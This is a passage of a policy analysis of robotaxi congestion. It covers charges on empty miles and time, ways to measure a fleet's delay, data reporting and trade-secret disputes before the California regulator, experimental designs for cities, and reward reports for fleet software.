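*Regulating Robotaxis* considers both a mileage tax and congestion pricing. It argues that a few companies can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of motorists can, and that regulating them will provoke less political resistance. That political advantage may fade as robotaxis become popular, as it did with Uber.

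A charge on empty miles alone would target the driving that least directly benefits passengers. In June 2026, Waymo's California cars drove 2.8 empty miles and 3.9 passenger miles per trip. At those distances, a charge of $1 per empty mile would cost the company $2.80 a trip, the same as a charge of about 42 cents on every mile. The empty-mile charge would give a much stronger incentive to improve dispatching, but it wouldn't apply to passenger miles, which delay other people just as much. It could also encourage the company to offer very cheap rides in the direction its cars were already going. Some of those riders would travel in a car that had to make the trip anyway, but others would take it out of its way.

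An advantage of charging by the minute is that it covers cars that stop in a traffic lane. Zhang and Nie cite a proposal by Schaller to charge $50 an hour in Midtown Manhattan and $20 an hour in the borough's other congested areas. Schaller expected this to reduce ride-hail demand by 8 per cent and mileage by 30 per cent. Mileage could fall that much more than demand only if companies responded mainly by keeping fewer empty cars on the street, which a charge on time should encourage.

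### The case against charging only one kind of car

Charging ride-hail cars for all the delay they cause can be a mistake if private cars pay nothing. Some of the riders deterred by the charge will drive instead, and their cars will delay people too. Economists call this a second-best problem, and Hall cites it as a reason to be cautious about taxing ride-hailing alone.

A simple version gives the right charge per trip as

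charge = external cost of the ride − f × unpaid external cost of driving,

where f is the share of deterred riders who would drive instead, and the others would take transit, walk or stay at home at little cost to anyone else. The Carnegie Mellon estimates were about $1 for a ride-hail trip and 60 cents for the same trip by private car. If 40 per cent of deterred riders would drive, the charge should be 76 cents instead of $1. If all of them would, it should be only 40 cents.

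Hall reports that in Agrawal and Zhao's theoretical model of a city, a tax on ride-hailing reduced congestion and improved welfare more than a general congestion charge that raised the same revenue. A general charge set at the best level did better than the ride-hail tax. The result probably depends on how easily riders in the model can switch to transit.

The argument for a lower charge on ride-hail cars is strong in a sprawling city where most riders own cars and roads are free to use. It is much weaker in lower Manhattan, where private cars already pay a toll and most people arrive by transit. The larger risk there is charging ride-hail cars too little at busy times, so that they fill the road space freed by drivers who stayed away because of the toll.

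## How could a city tell whether a fleet is causing less harm?

A city would have to know where and when the fleet's cars drive, how fast traffic moves on those streets, and how fast it would move with fewer of those cars. The totals that operators publish don't show any of this, and one total can improve while another gets worse.

### One fleet, three verdicts

Abdelhalim's figures for Waymo in California, from August 2023 to December 2025, support three different stories:

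| Indicator | Change | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty miles per trip | From about 5.1 to 2.8 | Much better |
| Share of miles driven empty | From 64% to between 43 and 45%, level since mid-2025 | Better, then stuck |
| Total empty miles | Up by roughly 13% a month | Much worse |

The number of trips grew by an average of 15 per cent a month, while empty miles per trip fell by about 2 per cent a month. Total empty miles therefore doubled about every six months.

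All three indicators are accurate, but each has a flaw. An operator would choose empty miles per trip, which leaves out how many trips there are. Critics who compare robotaxis with human drivers prefer the empty share of miles, as Open Plans did in New York, but that share falls when trips get longer, even if the cars drive just as far between passengers. Residents who oppose an expansion could cite total empty miles, which rise with almost any growth, even when the new trips replace taxi trips that involved more empty driving.

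None of the three indicators measures delay. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 empty trips a day on roads that take ten minutes when clear, with 800 trips on roads at half capacity and 200 on roads at full capacity. By the Bureau of Public Roads formula, each trip delays other people by a total of about 22 seconds on the quieter roads and six minutes on the full ones. Together, the empty trips cause 25 hours of delay a day. A year later, the fleet carries the same passengers with only 500 empty trips, but 300 of them are on full roads. All three indicators have improved, but the delay caused by empty trips has risen to 31 hours a day.

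### What cities can see

Waymo's totals come from quarterly reports to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride-hailing and robotaxi services in the state. Operators report every trip, including its location and mileage, but black out most of this in the public version, leaving monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles in each period. Outsiders can therefore calculate the share of miles driven empty across California, but not for a specific place and time, such as downtown San Francisco at six in the evening.

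The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires operators to report when a robotaxi stops for two minutes or more and can't continue without outside help. They must give the exact location and say whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bike lane or a bus stop. Waymo and an industry association warned that the public might misread data about routine driving. The association and Zoox also argued that the commission was going beyond passenger safety.

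The definition leaves out ordinary stops to let passengers in or out. Robotaxis make these stops on every trip, so the stops may well cause more total delay than breakdowns do. California requires operators to report pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the kerb, but a count doesn't show how long each car blocked the lane.

The commission left open how much of the new data operators could keep confidential. The question became important after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights and a backlog built up. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade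 secrets. In a later filing, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand. A rival might learn something about the size of the fleet from the total, but a city can't assess the disruption without it.

Reports from companies with human drivers have had more basic problems. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority examined the first public set of reports, covering September 2019 to August 2020, and found that Lyft's contained only 36 per cent of the required data. Lyft gave two totals for completed trips in California that differed by 49.7 million, and Uber gave two that differed by 9.3 million. Both companies told the San Francisco Public Press that they had complied with the California Public Utilities Commission's requests and questioned the study's conclusions. Uber's trip totals for the following year matched and Lyft's nearly did, but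 heavier redaction left fewer figures to compare.

Toronto's officials receive the trip records themselves, so they don't depend on company summaries. Young and colleagues used the published data to break down the driving by hour. It peaked between 7 and 8 pm, but a noticeable share was during the morning and evening rush.

New York's taxi commission publishes a record of every Uber and Lyft trip, with times, pickup and drop-off zones, distance, fare and driver pay. These records are good for counting trips in the toll zone. But they don't identify the car, so outsiders can't follow it from one passenger to the next and measure its empty driving.

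The Mobility Data Specification is a common format that companies can use to send cities data on vehicle locations and trips. Los Angeles developed it for shared scooters, and later versions cover taxis and ride-hailing. It saves each city from designing its own system, but it doesn't give a city the legal power to demand the data.

When San Francisco had no access to company records, it relied on vehicle positions that researchers collected from the apps. This took hundreds of staff hours and tens of thousands of dollars, and a company can block this kind of collection by changing its app.

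| Source | Who sees the detail | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| California robotaxi reports | State regulator | Monthly miles by period, for the whole state |
| Toronto trip records | City | Distance and time by period and hour, without double counting |
| New York trip records | Anyone, for trips with passengers | Trips by zone and time, but not empty miles |
| Mobility Data Specification | City, if it can require the data | Whatever the city publishes |
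| Positions from apps | Whoever collects them | Waiting cars and inferred trips, but not pickup driving |

### Trade secrets and riders' privacy

In August 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* ordered Uber, Lyft and two smaller companies to publish their trip records for 2021 to 2024. The public version would give the miles driven in each period, the fare, and the census block of each pickup and drop-off. A census block, the smallest area the US census uses, is often a single city block. The companies would round times to the nearest half-hour and remove exact coordinates and drivers' names.

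The companies objected that people could identify passengers by combining the records with other information. Jan Whittington and Feiyang Sun, two academics who analysed Lyft's data for the company, argued that a trip is identifiable if no other trip shares both its place and time. With times rounded to 15 minutes, they calculated that 69 to 98 per cent of trips met this test, depending on which details were included. Uber suggested publishing trips only in groups of at least 11 that shared a date, time and place.

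The commission replied that a unique trip doesn't reveal who took it. It pointed out that Chicago had published similar records for years, with times rounded to 15 minutes, and that neither Uber nor Lyft had reported a breach of passengers' privacy there. Lyft had given the example of someone using the data to find out where their spouse had gone, which the commission dismissed as speculative.

I think that example deserves more weight. A suspicious spouse already knows who the passenger is and when they left home, so if only one trip left that block in that half-hour, the record shows roughly where the passenger went. Chicago's experience is reassuring, but people who misuse the data this way have no reason to report it.

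The companies argued that the records were trade secrets because they would help competitors. The commission agreed, partly because the companies guarded the records and rivals would find them valuable. It also counted the work that the data would save San Francisco as evidence of the records' value. But it ordered publication because it thought the public interest was stronger.

Lyft challenged the order, and the California Public Utilities Commission suspended it for the 2021 to 2024 reports. In its July 2026 *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035*, the commission conceded that it had used the wrong legal test. To override a trade secret, those who want the data published must show specifically why they need it and that secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice; weighing the public interest in general isn't enough. The commission will also reconsider whether the trip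 data are private and, if so, whether rounding the times gives enough protection.

Publishing totals instead of individual trips would avoid much of this dispute. To study congestion, a city mainly needs half-hourly totals of the miles driven in each period on each group of streets. It could withhold very small totals without losing much information about congestion, because streets with only a few ride-hailing cars are rarely the ones those cars congest. Competitors could still learn something about demand from the totals, so the trade-secret objection would weaken but not disappear. The regulator would still need the individual records to check the totals.

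### What a city should measure

The research on San Francisco, Toronto and other cities suggests a minimum set of five measures:

- **Miles by period, place and hour.** These should include every mile on public roads, even when the operator has marked a car as unavailable. Odometer readings would provide a check on the total.
- **Occupancy, counted in separate parties as well as people.** Waymo's trips carry about 1.4 passengers on average, but this would be true of a service that carried only individuals, couples and families.
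- **Stops in traffic lanes.** The records should give the place and duration of each stop, including ordinary pickups and drop-offs.
- **Transit ridership by route and hour.** Occasional surveys should also ask riders how they would otherwise have travelled.
- **Road speeds from an independent source.** These should cover streets that the fleet rarely uses, for comparison.

The first and last of these are enough for a rough estimate of the delay that a fleet's driving causes. The calculation multiplies the delay to the fleet's own cars by four, as in the Bureau of Public Roads formula. If m is the number of miles the fleet drives on a street in a given hour, v is the actual speed and v₀ is the speed on a clear road, then

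delay ≈ Σ 4m(1/v − 1/v₀),

added up over all streets and hours.

Suppose traffic on a street moves at 20 mph when the road is clear, 19 mph at night and 10 mph in the evening rush. A mile takes six minutes in the rush, compared with three on a clear road, and a car that drives it then delays others by 12 minutes in total. At night, the same mile delays others by about 38 seconds. By this measure, removing one empty mile from the evening rush does as much good as removing 19 at night.

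This estimate leaves out the effect of stops and works best for small changes in the amount of driving. It also doesn't account for the private car trips the fleet replaces, so it can't show whether the city would have less delay without the fleet.

### Planning the comparison before the fleet grows

Erhardt and colleagues had to estimate in hindsight what San Francisco's traffic would have been without ride-hailing. A city that expects robotaxis can plan a better comparison by recording traffic speeds and transit ridership before they arrive, but it also needs to know the smallest effect that comparison could detect.

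A study has roughly an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error in Austin was about 1.8 percentage points, so a similarly precise study could reliably detect a change in journey times of about 5 per cent. In San Francisco and Austin, ride-hailing lengthened journeys by 1.3 to 1.5 per cent for each percentage point of traffic it made up. At that rate, a fleet would need to make up between 3 and 4 per cent of traffic for such a study to reliably detect its effect.

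Operators usually open a service one area at a time, so a city can compare areas that have it with areas that don't yet. Waymo's monthly growth in trips reached 50 per cent in mid-2024, when it expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its waiting list in San Francisco. But operators choose promising areas, where traffic may be changing anyway. Choosing among similar districts by lottery would remove that bias.

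Suppose 10 of 20 districts get the service first, and changes in journey times over a year typically differ between districts by about 4 percentage points for unrelated reasons. The standard error is 4 × √(2/10), or 1.8 points, so this design could also detect an effect of about 5 per cent. Cars that cross between districts would make the effect harder to detect.

A pause in service shows how traffic moves without the fleet, as it did in Austin, but the comparison can mislead if the cause of the pause also affects other traffic. Waymo suspended its Los Angeles service in June 2025 because of civil unrest, which could have changed how everyone else travelled. A pause during a power cut that puts out the traffic lights has the same problem. A planned pause on ordinary days would give a fairer comparison, though it would inconvenience riders and show only the short-term effect.

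A city could limit the number of empty cars in the centre on randomly chosen days. This resembles Didi's and Lyft's switching tests, except that the city would measure road speeds.

Suppose average journey times vary by 5 per cent from day to day, after allowing for the weekday, season and weather. By comparing 50 days when the fleet is limited with 50 ordinary days, a city could detect a 2.8 per cent change in journey times. With 200 of each, it could detect a 1.4 per cent change. If the fleet makes up 4 per cent of traffic and the limit takes a quarter of its cars off the road, the expected fall in journey times is about 1.4 per cent, so the test would take 400 days. Ten districts that each chose their limited days by a separate lottery could provide the same number of comparisons in 40 days, provided that a limit in one district hardly affects journey times in the others.

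All three designs would probably miss the effect of a fleet that makes up only half a per cent of traffic, so a city that found no effect early on could conclude little about a fleet ten times the size. The city could use the delay formula in the meantime and repeat the comparison as the fleet grows.

A city also needs legal authority to run such a test. As the San Francisco County Transportation Authority points out, California's cities can't regulate ride-hailing companies and depend on the state commission for robotaxis too. They would need the commission's help or the operator's consent.

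### Reward reports

Traffic data can show that delay has risen, but not whether a change in the software contributed. Gilbert and colleagues propose reward reports, which could help because they describe what a system optimises. Existing documentation, such as model cards and datasheets, describes a trained model or a dataset. A reward report is started before the system goes into use, and the operator keeps revising it afterwards.

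According to *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), an operator should report technical details and test results, name the people the system affects, and explain how they can contest its decisions. The operator should also distinguish performance metrics, which the system optimises, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but the system doesn't optimise, and explain why each oversight metric isn't part of the objective.

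Performance metrics for a ride-hailing fleet might be fares and waiting times, and oversight metrics might include delay to other traffic. The operator would have to explain in writing why its software doesn't count that delay. It would also list events that require a new review, such as a specified increase in delay downtown, and keep a dated log of changes.

One of the paper's illustrative reports covers software that recommends speeds to automated vehicles near a freeway exit in California. The software's reward covers collisions, steady speeds and safe distances between vehicles, while congestion and the number of vehicles getting through are oversight metrics. In the report's log, residents' complaints reveal that the software slows diesel vehicles and makes congestion worse for them. The operator adds a metric for diesel traffic, and a task force considers how to change the software.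 The reward leaves out this side effect, much as fleet software leaves out delay.

The paper's other examples are a chatbot, a game-playing system and a film recommender, so none covers a ride-hailing fleet. The engineering papers from Didi, Lyft and Uber already contain part of what a reward report would, including the objective and some test results. But they describe the software at one point in time and don't explain why it leaves out delay to other people.

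Operators would probably resist publishing more. In its 2025 order, the California commission noted that it had never asked ride-hailing companies to disclose their algorithms, which the companies regard as secret. A reward report could state which goals the software is designed to meet and when they change, without including the code. A city would still have to trust that the description was accurate, but it could test parts of it. For example, if the log showed that an operator had given more weight to short waits in March, the city could check whether empty driving and downtown delay rose in April.
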